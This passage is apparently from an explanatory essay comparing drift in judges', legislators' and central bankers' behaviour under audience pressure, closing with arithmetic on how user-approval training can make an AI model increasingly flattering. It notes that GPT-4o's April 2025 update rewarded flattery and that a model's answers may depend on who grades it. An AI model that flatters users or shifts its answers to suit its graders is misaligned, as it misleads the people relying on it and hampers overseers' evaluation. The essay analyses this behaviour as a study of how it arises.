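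Executive service didn't keep three Democratic appointees from moving right on the Court. Stanley Reed had been solicitor general, Robert Jackson attorney general and Byron White deputy attorney general. Dorf's rule about executive experience covers only Republicans since Nixon, and in *Why Do Some Republican Supreme Court Justices "Evolve" While Others Don't?*, Dorf (2007) wrote that the latest term cast some doubt even on that.

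The political scientists Ryan Owens and Justin Wedeking connect drift with inconsistency in the justices' early views. A person whose opinions never fitted together tightly has more room to change than one with a settled system. This could explain why two justices who have the same friends and read the same newspapers behave differently, and it allows for drift in any direction. It is also compatible with the audience explanation, since praise may most affect people who are undecided.

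### New colleagues, experience and a moving centre

Justices also respond to each other. *Drift, Draft, or Drag* examines 26 years between 1938 and 1994 in which the Court's membership changed. For each, it compares how far the Court's average position moved with how far it would have moved if the sitting justices had stayed still. When Thomas replaced Thurgood Marshall in 1991, the average should have moved 0.745 points right, but it moved only 0.543. The other eight justices must therefore have moved left by an average of about 0.23 points.

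The sitting justices offset part of the change in 14 of the 26 years, removing about half of it on average. They amplified it in four years and hardly reacted in seven, and one year was unclear. Justices whose own position became more isolated usually moved furthest against the newcomer. But the direction and size of the replacement alone explain only about 8% of the variation in how individual justices moved.

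The later period also gives some reason to doubt the theory. The sitting justices moved left in all eight membership changes between 1975 and 1994. Six of the replacements were more conservative than the justices they succeeded, which fits the theory. The other two, Scalia for Burger and Ruth Bader Ginsburg for White, were slightly more liberal on the scale in their first terms, so under the theory the sitting justices should have moved right, but they still moved left. A steady leftward drift from some other cause, including elite approval, would produce the same pattern. The pattern could also be partly an artefact of the scores.

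The study's own explanation is that justices protect the Court's credibility by preventing sudden changes in the law. This is also a concern for reputation, but with the public, the audience that Baum and Devins consider less important. Another possibility is personal friction, as ABA Journal mentions speculation that O'Connor moved towards the centre because Scalia disparaged her opinions.

Justices may also change as they learn the job. *Acclimation and Attitudes* (Stefko and Hurwitz, 2004) found that new justices follow precedent more often than experienced colleagues do, and rely more on their own attitudes as the years pass. On this account, a justice's convictions could stay the same while the votes change, because the justice gradually realises how free the job is. Votes should then move towards those convictions, whatever they are. Scalia's early move right is a plausible example,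 but O'Connor's late move towards the centre is not.

Finally, some justices may not have moved. David Strauss, the law professor who doubted that Roberts would grow more moderate, argued that new appointees had changed the Court around its older members. Greenhouse makes this point about Stevens, a typical moderate Republican when he arrived in 1975 and probably the most liberal justice by the time he left. She thinks he would have been somewhere in the middle of the Warren Court of the 1950s and 1960s. But a shift in the Court's centre can't explain Blackmun's reversal on the death penalty.

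### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ most clearly in who should move, in which direction and when.

| Explanation | Who should move | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite approval | Justices who value that elite's esteem | Towards the elite's views | Over the whole career, mainly in cases the elite follows |
| No executive experience | Republicans new to the federal government | Left | After they arrive in Washington |
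| Inconsistent early views | Justices without a settled outlook | Either | At any time |
| Reaction to colleagues | Those furthest from the newcomer | Against the newcomer | Soon after an appointment |
| Learning on the job | New justices of every kind | Towards their own convictions | Mostly in the early years |
| A moving centre | Nobody; steady justices only appear to move | Away from the Court's new centre | When members or cases change |

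A single career can fit several of these explanations. O'Connor began moving left around 1991. By then she had been in Washington for a decade, Scalia had been criticising her for several years, and conservative replacements for Brennan and Marshall had just arrived. Her record is consistent with explanations based on press praise, new colleagues and Dorf's rule. The only explanation it clearly counts against is learning on the job.

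Comparing groups of justices is of limited help in deciding between Lynch and Dorf, because the groups overlap. Six of the seven justices associated with the Federalist Society had worked in the federal executive, while of the nine other Republican appointees who have served since 1982, only Rehnquist and Burger had. So almost any difference between the groups that supports Lynch will also support Dorf, since the two accounts differ only on Rehnquist, Burger and Barrett.

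Rehnquist had executive experience but no link to the Society in Lynch's data. His long-run scores moved left, which fits the audience explanation better than Dorf's, although his support for civil liberties claims had fallen slightly by his seventh to tenth terms. Burger's scores moved in both directions. Barrett belonged to the Society but never worked in the executive branch. Dorf's rule therefore implies that she will drift left, while Lynch's result implies that she won't. She joined the Court only in 2020, so it is too early to tell which is right. Roberts has both backgrounds and has moved left, which neither account would predict.

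There are few justices to study, but researchers can learn more from each one by examining votes on particular issues. In *Collegial Influence and Judicial Voting Change* (2007), Scott Meinke and Kevin Scott track whether individual justices switch sides on recurring questions, such as when courts may admit evidence from a police search, as their colleagues change. This avoids relying on a single ideological score for a whole term. Someone could test the audience explanation in a similar way, by comparing a justice's votes on subjects that journalists and law professors follow closely with votes on obscure ones. A justice who moved left on abortion and free speech but did not move on tax and pensions would be better evidence for the audience explanation than another comparison of group averages, provided the justice's views on abortion and speech had not been less settled to begin with.

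## Trial judges who must face re-election

Trial judges in 39 American states must win votes to keep their jobs, and they know the date of the vote years ahead. If approval affects how they sentence, the effect should be strongest as that date approaches.

Fixed election dates avoid several of the problems that make justices' careers hard to interpret. Liberal praise for Harry Blackmun followed his votes, so it is hard to tell which caused which, but a judge's sentences can't change an election date fixed by law. Researchers can also compare a judge with herself at different points in a term, so lasting differences between judges, such as upbringing or early career, can't explain the results. Where judges run in different years, a crime wave reaches a judge with nine years left and a judge with one month left at the same time, so it can't explain a difference in their sentences. The samples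 contain hundreds of judges and tens of thousands of sentences, compared with 26 long-serving justices.

Sentences are also easier to measure than ideology. They are given in months, and many states publish guidelines that recommend a range based on the crime and the defendant's record. Comparing sentences with those ranges is a good but incomplete way to account for changes in the mix of cases.

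### Pennsylvania's ten-year terms

Pennsylvania's trial judges win their seats in contested elections and then face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, with no opponent. In *Accountability and Coercion*, the political scientists Huber and Gordon (2004) considered this a demanding test of whether voters influence judges, because long terms and uncontested votes should make these judges about as independent of voters as elected judges can be. They analysed 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, robbery and rape from the 1990s.

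Their measure of electoral proximity is the share of the term that has passed, so it runs from 0 just after a vote to 1 on the next election day. In simplified form, they estimated

preferred sentence = case factors + judge and year averages + β × proximity

The case factors include the guideline range, the type of crime and whether the defendant pleaded guilty. The preferred sentence in the equation is an estimate of what a judge would have chosen without the legal minimums and maximums. β was between 2.9 and 4.3 months, depending on what else the equation included. The median sentence was about 12 months, so moving from the start of a term to the end lengthened the preferred sentence by 24% to 37%. The effect on the sentences judges actually imposed was about two-thirds as large. Across all the cases, it added an estimated 1,818 to 2,705 years in prison.

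Huber and Gordon think judges get harsher because of what voters are likely to hear about. Voters know very little about trial judges, and the few cases they hear about nearly always involve too little punishment. A prisoner who commits another crime soon after release makes the news, but a sentence that was three years too long seldom does. In 1986 a Chicago judge lost an election after acquitting a man accused of attacking a police officer. On this theory every judge, even one with fairly liberal constituents, has reason to become harsher before an election.

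Huber and Gordon predicted each judge's harshness from age, sex and experience as a prosecutor, and estimated that even the harshest judge lengthened sentences by at least 2.5 months over a term. This counts against a rival theory that judges move towards their voters' views and that most start out more lenient than their voters. If that were so, the harshest judges should soften as the vote approaches.

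Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, reached a different conclusion with Pennsylvania data. They found evidence that judges with a record of severe sentences become more lenient before elections, while judges with a lenient record become harsher. Past sentences measure harshness more directly than age and sex do. But a judge who has had an unusually severe run tends to look milder afterwards by chance, so this kind of test is convincing only if the softening is concentrated before elections. Both sides link the change in sentencing to the vote, but they disagree about its direction.

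### Washington State and the search for other causes

Washington's judges serve four-year terms, and challengers must file by late July of the election year. Sitting judges filed for re-election 456 times between 1995 and 2006, and in only 39 of those cases did they face an opponent in the primary. In the other cases, the risk of losing the seat to a challenger ended at the filing deadline.

*Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2012) examined 18,447 sentences for assault, robbery, rape and murder. Sentences were 6.8 months longer at the end of a judge's election cycle than at the beginning, about 10% of the 67-month average.

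Most of the increase came from exceptional sentences. Judges exceeded the guideline range in about 6% of these cases, and they became about three percentage points more likely to do so over the cycle. When Berdejó and Yuchtman replaced every sentence outside the range with the nearest sentence inside it, the increase shrank to half a month. The guidelines therefore seem to have restrained sentencing effectively when judges stayed within them.

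Berdejó and Yuchtman then looked for the same pattern in places where electoral pressure should be weak or absent. The standard error measures how uncertain each estimate is, and the true figure probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

| Sentences examined | Change over Washington's election cycle (months) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crimes, all judges | +6.8 | 2.2 |
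| Less visible crimes | +0.1 | 0.2 |
| Serious crimes in neighbouring Oregon | −0.7 | 2.9 |
| Serious crimes, retiring judges in their last term | +1.2 | 7.0 |
| Serious crimes, the same judges in terms when they faced election | +16.4 | 7.5 |

The result for less visible crimes, based on more than 250,000 sentences, is the most informative. It suggests that judges changed their behaviour only where the public was likely to notice. Oregon elects its judges on a different schedule, so a regional change in crime or policing should have appeared there too. The estimate for retiring judges is too imprecise to help much, since it is compatible with both no cycle and a cycle larger than the state average.

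The timing of other officials' campaigns doesn't match the changes in sentencing. Washington's mayors run in odd-numbered years, and its local prosecutors run in the even-numbered years between presidential elections. The governor and attorney general run in the same years as the judges, but they campaign until November, whereas unchallenged judges' sentences became shorter at the end of July.

Lawyers don't seem to have produced the cycle by changing plea bargains or by delaying more sympathetic cases until after the deadline. The estimate was similar with and without adjustments for plea bargains and guideline ranges. If lawyers had delayed those cases, sentences in the first quarter after the deadline would have been unusually lenient compared with the next two quarters, but they weren't.

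### The same judge in front of different voters

North Carolina offers a better way to separate a judge's own views from electoral pressure. Its judges run for election in a home district but must move to another every six months. Abrams, Galbiati and colleagues (2019), in *Electoral Sentencing Cycles*, used the state's records of 343,776 felony sentencing decisions from 1998 to 2010 to compare how judges sentenced at home and away as their elections approached.

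Sentences rose by about 10% before an election, but only when judges were sitting in their home district and had an opponent. Opponents were a serious threat in North Carolina, where judges won just 44% of contested elections. Sentences did not change significantly when judges sat in other districts. *Electoral Sentencing Cycles* (2023), the published version of the study, reports the same pattern. If an approaching election had changed judges' views about punishment, or merely made them tense, their sentences would have risen in other districts too. This is the best evidence from these states that judges' behaviour changes while their values stay the same. The distinction also matters for an AI model whose answers depend on who is grading it.

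The cycle isn't universal. Huber and Gordon later studied Kansas and, as Berdejó and Yuchtman note, found cycles in districts with contested party elections but none in districts with yes-or-no votes, even though judges in Pennsylvania had shown a cycle under yes-or-no votes. Abrams and colleagues cite research on 11 states in which cycles depended on how competitive the elections were. The 10% figure is therefore a poor guide to states where judges rarely face a challenger, although Washington's judges responded to the mere possibility of one.

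### Preferences and incentives in Kansas

A sentencing cycle shows how much judges change within a term, but not what they would do if they never faced another election, because even a judge who has just won may be thinking about the next vote. Lim (2008), in *Turnover and Accountability of Appointed and Elected Judges*, tried to estimate this using data from Kansas, where the governor appoints judges in 17 districts and voters elect them in the other 14. Appointed judges later face a yes-or-no vote, and none of them lost one between 1980 and 2006.

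Lim rated each of 243 judges' sentencing over every two-year period on a five-level scale, from harshest to most lenient. Elected judges were at the most lenient level 41.3% of the time in liberal districts and 2.8% in conservative ones. Appointed judges sentenced in much the same way in both kinds of district. Either liberal and conservative districts had elected different people, or similar people were responding to different voters.

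To separate these explanations, Lim assumed that each judge has a lasting preference for harsh, standard or lenient sentences. In simplified form, the judge chooses the level with the highest total of

pay and prestige + fit with own preference + 0.9 × expected value of the future

Judges expect a better future if they keep their seats, and their chance of doing so depends partly on the sentences they give. The factor of 0.9 means that they give somewhat less weight to the next two years than to the present. Their sentences reflect their own preferences most clearly when they have little to lose, either because they are sure to win or because they could do as well elsewhere. Lim therefore used the judges' years in private practice, which affect what they could earn after leaving the bench but are rarely known to voters. She estimated that the non-financial rewards of the job were worth about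 $175,000 over two years, compared with pay of about $200,000, so most judges had a good deal to lose.

Lim then simulated giving the elected judges life tenure. Their most lenient decisions became about half as common in liberal districts and more common in conservative ones. Electoral pressure had apparently been pushing judges towards local opinion, whether lenient or severe, whereas in Pennsylvania it pushed them towards severity. But even with life tenure, elected judges would have chosen the standard level only 28% of the time, compared with 49% for appointed judges, so the two systems also select different people. Lim concludes in the published article, *Preferences and Incentives of Appointed and Elected Public Officials* (2013), that appointment satisfies voters by selecting judges with similar preferences, while election works mainly through judges' wish to be re-elected.

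The model assumes that each judge's preference never changes, so it can't detect value drift. If a judge came to believe in harsher sentences after several campaigns, the change could appear in the model only as a response to incentives or as chance. The simulation also assumes that judges would return to their original preferences once the pressure lifted.

### Does severity fall back after the election?

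Suppose a judge gives 60 months for a typical robbery at the start of a term and 66 months just before the election. If she returns to 60 afterwards, she was responding to an incentive and her values probably haven't changed. If she instead starts the next term at 66 and ends it at 72, that would be value drift, because her sentences rise before each election and don't come back down.

In Washington, average sentences were above the top of the guideline range in the last year of the cycle but almost never were in the first three years. They dropped sharply as soon as the cycle ended, and the next three quarters didn't differ significantly from one another. Berdejó and Yuchtman gave each calendar year its own average, and nearly all the judges ran in the same years, so their 10% estimate depends largely on this drop within election years.

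Comparing different judges in Pennsylvania, Huber and Gordon found that each additional term on the bench went with sentences about 1.5 to 1.8 months longer at the start of a term. When they compared judges only with themselves, each additional term went with sentences 0.7 months shorter, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that experienced judges were harsher because of differences between judges rather than because re-election had changed them. But the test is weak. The data cover ten years and a term lasts ten years, so hardly any judge could pass more than one election. A judge's count of terms also rises just when the next election is furthest away, which makes the effect of another term hard to separate from the effect of a distant election.

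These studies could easily miss a small ratchet. If the judge in the example fell back to 61 months instead of 60, and that baseline rose by another month after each later election, she would be five months harsher after five terms. That is almost as large as the swing within each election cycle, but one month per term is well within the studies' margin of error. The yearly averages also hide any drift that all judges share, because the method attributes it to the year. Berdejó and Yuchtman had a longer set of Washington records, covering five elections between 1985 and 2006, but the records don't identify the judges, so they can't be used to follow a judge's career.

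Retirement ought to show what happens when the pressure of re-election ends for good. However, Berdejó and Yuchtman tested whether retiring judges became harsher *during* their last term, and a judge who had become permanently harsh would show no increase either. The average sentence was 68 months in those final terms and 72 months in the same judges' terms before elections. The difference may reflect relief from pressure, but the averages aren't adjusted for differences in the cases. There is good evidence that judges change their sentences for voters and then change most of the way back, but poor evidence on whether 20 years of doing so alters what they think a crime deserves.

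### Isn't responsiveness the point of elections?

A defender of judicial elections could accept all these findings and see nothing wrong. In the 1990s, about 85% of Americans in a national survey said local courts weren't harsh enough, and elections are supposed to make officials respond to voters. Voters don't always push judges to be harsher, either. In *The Electoral Connection in Court*, Boston and Silveira found some evidence that judges from liberal districts became more lenient after North Carolina moved from statewide to local judicial elections in 1996. In *Elections Improve Support for State Trial Court Judges in the United States*, Stone and Olson found that survey respondents preferred elected judges to appointed ones, although this didn't affect how legitimate they thought the courts were.

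This is a good reply to anyone who thinks judges should ignore the public entirely, but it doesn't justify a cycle in which sentences get harsher before each election. If the voters' preferred sentence is right, judges are too lenient for most of the term, and if the judges' own preference is right, they are too harsh at the end. Either way, two people who commit the same crime can receive different sentences because of when they are sentenced. Huber and Gordon accept that some people will think democratic control is worth this inconsistency, and they point out that regular review by a governor or a commission might produce a cycle too.

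Judges may also be responding to opinions that voters would not hold if they knew more. In a 1989 experiment that Huber and Gordon describe, almost everyone who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one, while far fewer of those who read a detailed account of the court proceedings thought the sentence too lenient. *The Judge, the Politician, and the Press* (Lim, Snyder and Strömberg, 2015) found that newspaper coverage lengthened the sentences that judges in nonpartisan elections gave for violent crimes. Coverage had no significant effect on appointed judges, which counts somewhat against the idea that press attention alone sways judges whose jobs don't depend on voters. But local crime reporting is a different kind of pressure from decades of praise or criticism in the national press.

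## Members of Congress, central bankers and public agencies

Members of the US Congress take up a consistent ideological position when they arrive and keep it, the political scientist Keith Poole argued in *Changing minds?* (2007), which looked at votes from 1947 to 2002. This suggests that a long career in front of an audience is not enough to change people's values, since members of the House of Representatives face the voters every two years, some of them for decades.

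Poole gave each member one ideal point on a two-dimensional map for their entire career. For each vote, the software draws the line that best separates the members who voted yes from those who voted no. It then moves each member to the spot that is on the wrong side of the fewest lines, and repeats both steps. Representatives and senators vote separately, so Poole used people who had served in both chambers to put everyone on the same map. Known party switchers get two positions, one for each party.

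If members drifted far, a single position would fit their votes badly. Voteview's *Optimal Classification Scores* (2015) applies the method to Congresses back to 1789, and one fixed position per member correctly classifies 88% of 15.7 million votes. Guessing that every member voted with the majority would be right about two-thirds of the time. This is good evidence against large movements but weaker evidence against small ones because, as with Antonin Scalia, a member who moves a little changes only the few votes whose dividing lines fall between the old and new positions.

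### How a chamber polarises while its members stay put

The two parties in the House have moved far apart since the 1970s, which seems hard to square with Poole's result. But a party's average can move in two ways. If the party stays the same size and *s* is the share of members who remain,

change in party average = s × (average movement of those who stay) + (1 − s) × (newcomers' average − leavers' average)

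Suppose half of a party's members leave and their successors are 0.2 points further right. The party's average moves 0.1 points right, although nobody has changed position.

Researchers disagree about how much each part contributes. The most widely used scores, called DW-NOMINATE, allow each member's position to change at a constant rate over a career. By these scores, about half of the recent polarisation comes from sitting members changing position. Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder (2022), in *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress*, suspected that the subjects of the votes had changed, rather than the members. They used answers to a questionnaire that the organisation Project Vote Smart sends to candidates, including only the questions asked at all seven elections from 1996 to 2008. In the table below, positive numbers are movements to the right. The vote scores and survey scores use different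 scales, so only their directions are comparable.

| Measure | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Votes: change among members who served from 1996 to 2008 | +0.098 | −0.012 |
| Survey: candidates' change from one election to the next | +0.008 | 0.000 |
| Votes: newcomers minus leavers | +0.141 | +0.033 |
| Survey: newcomers minus leavers | +0.105 | −0.042 |

Long-serving Republicans seem to have drifted right in their votes. But candidates of both parties hardly changed their answers to the fixed questions, and by those answers new Republican members were clearly more conservative than those who left. Moskowitz and colleagues conclude that replacement explains virtually all of the polarisation in this period. Social policy also made up about 15% of House votes, compared with a more typical 9%, and new members were much more divided on cultural issues than departing members.

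Candidates revised some of their answers rather than simply copying out the old ones. After the attacks of September 2001, 69 switched to supporting more money for defence intelligence and three switched the other way. Between 2004 and 2006, 22% switched to favouring troop withdrawal from Iraq, and one candidate did the reverse. So politicians do change their minds about particular policies in response to events, without becoming more liberal or conservative overall.

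The survey is less conclusive about slow drift. The Republican change of 0.008 is small, but it covers only two years. At that rate, the change over 12 years would be about 0.05, and it could be as much as 0.16 within the margin of error, which is more than the gap between new and departing Republicans. The members who answered at least twice were also volunteers, about 28% of those who served.

Even so, some of the apparent drift among Supreme Court justices could have the same cause as the movement among Republicans that DW-NOMINATE showed and the fixed questions did not. DW-NOMINATE, like Martin and Quinn's scores, estimates a dividing line for each vote, but this did not prevent the discrepancy.

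If members rarely change their positions, voters must influence policy mainly by electing people who already agree with them. Ryan (2022) examined votes in congressional committees and found that members match their districts when first elected but don't respond when the districts change. Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws with opinion in their districts. The legislators voted with the local majority 66% of the time, mostly because of their own ideology. Competitive elections and media attention were not reliably related to how often they did so.

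### When no election lies ahead

A member of Congress who has announced her retirement no longer needs voters' approval. If needing it had kept her from voting according to her real views, her votes should now change. *Out of Office, Out of Step?* (Schönenberger, 2024) reviews the research and reports that most studies find no such change.

There are exceptions. *Representation, Voluntary Retirement, and Shirking in the Last Term* (Tien, 2001) found that members who retired voluntarily did depart from their voters' views. It used an interest group's ratings of members, which other researchers had adjusted to be comparable over time. Rothenberg and Sanders (2000) also reported a small effect, which set off a dispute about how to compare scores from different Congresses. Crespin, Carson and Jenkins objected that the pair's later evidence depended on merging two measures of departure into one.

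Retirement has a clearer effect on effort. Members miss many more votes in their last term and begin to speak differently on the House floor, according to Good Authority's *When members of Congress announce their retirement, this is how they change*. State legislators who reach a term limit also do less work, but Schönenberger notes that their positions don't measurably change.

Members of Congress may keep voting the same way before retirement for several reasons. A member may never have pandered, or may have pandered for 20 years and come to believe the positions she took. Voters may have removed the members who disagreed with them long before retirement age. And a member who privately decided to leave two years before announcing it might have changed her votes before the announcement.

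Schönenberger avoids some of these problems by studying members who wanted to stay and narrowly lost. After a November election, the old Congress can keep meeting until January, so defeated members vote on the same bills as re-elected ones. He calculated

effect of losing = losers' change in score after the election − winners' change in score after the election

for narrow losers and narrow winners of the same party in the same Congress. Losing moved members about 0.1 points towards their own party's extreme, on a scale from −1 to 1. Democrats became more liberal and Republicans more conservative.

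Anger at the voters is unlikely to explain the shift. Anger should be greatest among members who expected to win, but the effect was larger among those who had looked likely to lose. Defeated members also skipped more votes, but their absences didn't account for the shift.

These members had apparently been holding back to please voters, and they stopped within weeks of losing. Their behaviour changed when their audience did, as it did for North Carolina's judges when they sat away from home, but their own views seem to have stayed the same. If years of holding back had altered those views, long-serving members who lost should move less of the way back to their party's extreme than newer members who lost. An average across all the losing members can't show whether that happened.

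### Central bankers who change camps

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Its voters are the Federal Reserve's governors, whom the president appoints for terms of up to 14 years, and a group of regional bank presidents, most of whom take turns voting. None of them faces an election, but reporters and investors study their statements closely. Observers call a member who seems to put fighting inflation first a hawk, and one who seems to put growth and jobs first a dove.

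Istrefi (2019), in *In Fed Watchers' Eyes*, measured these reputations by reading about 20,000 newspaper articles and business reports on 130 members who served between 1960 and 2015. Bordo and Istrefi (2018), in *Perceived FOMC*, compared the members who kept one reputation with those who switched.

| Reputation | Members | Median years served | Longest service (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk throughout | 51 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
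| Dove throughout | 39 | 5.3 | 23.0 |
| Switched | 31 | 10.8 | 20.3 |
| Unknown | 9 | 2.3 | 8.1 |

About a quarter of members switched between hawk and dove, and they typically served longer than the rest, as slow drift would predict. But a longer career also gives a member more occasions to switch and reporters more time to notice. Some hawks and doves kept their reputations for more than 20 years, so long service in front of an attentive press doesn't make everyone switch.

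The timing of the switches suggests that events mattered more than length of service. Several doves became hawks between 1969 and 1974, as inflation climbed towards 12%. More members turned hawkish in the early 1990s, when central bankers were debating whether to aim for zero inflation. In the late 1990s some hawks became doves after the chairman, Alan Greenspan, argued that rising productivity allowed faster growth without inflation.

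A reputation can also change because observers correct a mistake. Bordo and Istrefi count Greenspan as a switcher, but they quote the economists Alan Blinder and Ricardo Reis, who thought the media had taken almost a decade to notice that he was a dove by the committee's standards. Reporters can also miss a real change and keep repeating a label that no longer fits. Istrefi found, however, that the labels matched the interest rates members argued for in private, which the press learned only years later.

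### Inflation experience and votes

Another explanation for differences among rate-setters is the inflation they have lived through. Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, estimated what each member would forecast by learning only from inflation since birth. Leaving out seasonal patterns and the tendency of high inflation to persist, the rule is roughly

new forecast = old forecast + (3.044 / age in quarters) × (actual inflation − old forecast)

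A 40-year-old revises the forecast by about 1.9% of a surprise and a 70-year-old by about 1.1%, because the older person has more past experience to weigh against the surprise.

The researchers compared these forecasts with 7,350 votes cast between 1951 and 2014. Members' forecasts at the same meeting usually differed by only about 0.1 percentage points, but a forecast higher by that amount raised the chance of dissenting for tighter policy by 1.2 percentage points, from about 4%. It lowered the chance of dissenting for looser policy by about 0.8 points, from 2.4%. Henry Wallich, a governor from 1974 to 1986 who had lived through Germany's hyperinflation as a child, dissented 26 times in their data, 24 of them for tighter policy.

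Malmendier and colleagues think experience mainly changes what members expect, and has less effect on what they care about. Members' inflation forecasts for reports to Congress leaned towards their personal experience, as their votes did. A rate-setter who votes for higher rates because she expects more inflation may have the same values as before.

Officials can also change gradually in this way without anyone's approval, since each year in office adds to their experience. The change need not continue in one direction. In the late 1970s the youngest members had the highest forecasts on this measure, but from the mid-1980s, after inflation had fallen, the youngest had lower forecasts than their elders.

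### How an agency can drift

An institution drifts when its decisions or prevailing outlook change gradually without anyone deciding that they should. At the Federal Reserve, this happens both through conversion, when officials change their views, and through replacement, when new officials bring different ones. Outsiders may also press the institution to act differently while its staff think as they did before.

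Recruitment makes a large difference at the Fed. In Bordo and Istrefi's data, 31 of the 57 governors were steady doves and 14 were steady hawks. Of the 73 regional bank presidents, 37 were steady hawks and only eight were steady doves. The US president chooses the governors, while the regional banks' boards choose the bank presidents, and some of those banks have a long tradition of worrying about inflation.

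The balance among voters can shift even when nobody joins, leaves or changes their mind, because the regional presidents' votes rotate every year. From 1987 to 2007, each one-unit rise in Bordo and Istrefi's measure of the balance between hawks and doves was associated with an interest rate about 0.18 percentage points higher than economic forecasts would predict. A strong majority of doves was associated with a rate about 0.8 points lower. Someone who looked only at the Fed's decisions could easily conclude that members had changed their views when only the set of voters had changed.

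Outside pressure is harder to distinguish from a sincere change of mind. In 1989 a bill in Congress called on the Fed to bring inflation down to zero, and several Fed policymakers turned hawkish over the next few years. They may have been responding to politicians, or to the same arguments that had persuaded the politicians.

According to a saying credited to both the historian Robert Conquest and the journalist John O'Sullivan, organisations drift left unless they are built not to. The Fed is a fair but imperfect test, since monetary doves are only loosely equivalent to the political left. Its members switched in both directions, and two of the three main waves were towards the hawks. House Republicans moved right, but the saying doesn't apply to conservative parties. Neither case supports a general leftward pull, though two institutions are too few to rule one out. A better test would follow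 individual staff at many agencies, to separate a leftward trend among people who stayed from changes in who applied and who quit.

### What goes with stability

Party membership seems to keep legislators' votes steady. Shor (2026) collected 528 cases of state legislators who changed party between 1974 and 2024. A poor ideological fit with the old party was by far the best predictor of switching, and district opinion added little. The switchers' voting records then changed by amounts that varied by person and state. So a legislator's record is steady partly because of the party, which can punish members who stray and supplies their colleagues and friends. The members in Schönenberger's study who lost their seats stayed as loyal to party leaders as before, even though they had stopped holding back to please voters.

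A public record probably also discourages members of Congress from changing position, because it makes reversals easy to spot. Reporters covered Senator John McCain's reversals on tax cuts and offshore drilling, for instance, and most politicians want to avoid such stories. Supreme Court justices' votes are also public, but no party leadership can discipline them, which may be one reason their positions appear to shift more.

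Publicity can also make officials appear to agree more than they do. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after five years. Over the next two decades, governors cast six dissenting votes, compared with 71 by regional presidents. The governors had probably not all come to agree with the chair. When open dissent is rare, the tone of officials' speeches, which Malmendier and colleagues also measured, may be a better guide to what they think than their votes.

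Early convictions seem to last as well. In a 1985 survey that Bordo and Istrefi describe, every economics graduate student at Chicago agreed that inflation is primarily a monetary phenomenon, while 46% of those at Harvard disagreed. About 15 years later, the Chicago graduates still held that belief most strongly. Rate-setters who hadn't trained as economists switched camps somewhat more often than economists did (33% compared with 23%), and more of them never dissented (60% compared with 34%). This fits the idea that justices with unsettled early views are the most likely to drift, although people without a firm theory of inflation may just be more willing to defer to colleagues who have one.

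## How small training updates add up

Training makes some of a model's possible answers to a question more common and others rarer, but the possible answers stay the same. Similarly, a party in Congress can move right even if none of its members does, because voters replace some of them with people further right. When users' approval decides which answers become more common, simple arithmetic shows how quickly a trait can spread, where a trait is any feature of the answers that someone can count, such as flattery or refusal.

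### A slight preference for flattery

Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them contain flattery. Users approve of 62% of the flattering answers (62) and 58% of the others (522), and the developer trains the next version only on these 584 approved answers. Flattery appears in 10.6% of them, up from 10% of the original answers, and the next version flatters at that higher rate.

The odds of flattery start at 1 to 9. Each round multiplies them by 0.62/0.58, or about 1.069, so after n rounds

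odds of flattery = (1/9) × 1.069^n

| Rounds | Share of answers with flattery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 10.6% |
| 10 | 17.8% |
| 20 | 29.7% |
| 33 | 50.1% |
| 50 | 75.7% |
| 66 | 90.1% |

The share passes half after about 33 rounds, although no round adds more than 1.7 percentage points and nobody decides that the model should flatter. A company that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, would reach that point in a week. It would take more than six years at the rate of GPT-4o's first year, which had five major updates.

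These figures are made up, but real feedback has also rewarded flattery, most visibly in GPT-4o's April 2025 update. The calculation assumes that the approval rates stay at 62% and 58% as flattery spreads, but users who enjoy a compliment in one answer out of ten may tire of compliments in half of them, and the gap could then close or reverse. It treats each answer as either flattering or not, and it leaves out chance, which could lower the share of flattering answers in a round with few ratings. It also assumes that no other reward favours accuracy, no penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version, and nobody checks for flattery before release.

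The example also assumes that the next version reproduces the approved answers in exactly the proportions found in its training data. Real training adjusts weights that affect every answer, so training on one kind of conversation can change answers in others. The approval gap also has to exist among answers to the same request. If flattery is merely more common in cheerful conversations, where users approve of almost everything, flattering answers will have a higher approval rate overall, but this difference alone would not make the answers in any particular conversation more flattering.

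### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published a general equation for this kind of change, to describe how natural selection alters a population. The average level of a trait can change because members with more of the trait become more or less common, which is selection, or because the members themselves change, which is transmission. Applied to a model's answers, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

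The trait score *s* measures how much of the trait an answer has. The weight ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, so an ω of 1.1 means training made the answer 10% more likely. The covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability, negative if they tend to lose it, and zero if there is no such tendency.

The equation follows from the definitions. The new average of the trait is the old population's average of ω × s, plus the contribution from the members' own changes. Because ω averages 1, subtracting the old average of s from the average of ω × s leaves the covariance of ω and s.

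In the flattery example, *s* is 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for any other. Training multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 0.62/0.584, or 1.062, and of each other answer by 0.58/0.584, or 0.993. For a yes-or-no trait with share *p*, the covariance is

p × (1 − p) × (ω for answers with the trait − ω for answers without it)

With *p* at 0.1, this is about 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points, as before. The factor p × (1 − p) is small when nearly all answers have the trait or nearly all lack it, so the trait spreads slowly at first, fastest when *p* is around one half, and slowly again near the end. A trait that no answer contains can't spread.

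Transmission is zero here because an answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. In the terms used for Congress, the answers change entirely through replacement rather than conversion, even though a single model has changed its behavior.

The equation works for any population. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) applies it to institutions and splits selection into a part between groups and a part among the individuals within them. A similar split would suit chatbots. Approval can change a product through training, and it can also draw users from one product to another. This movement of users would make the average answer people receive more flattering even if no model changed.

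### Traits that nobody meant to reward

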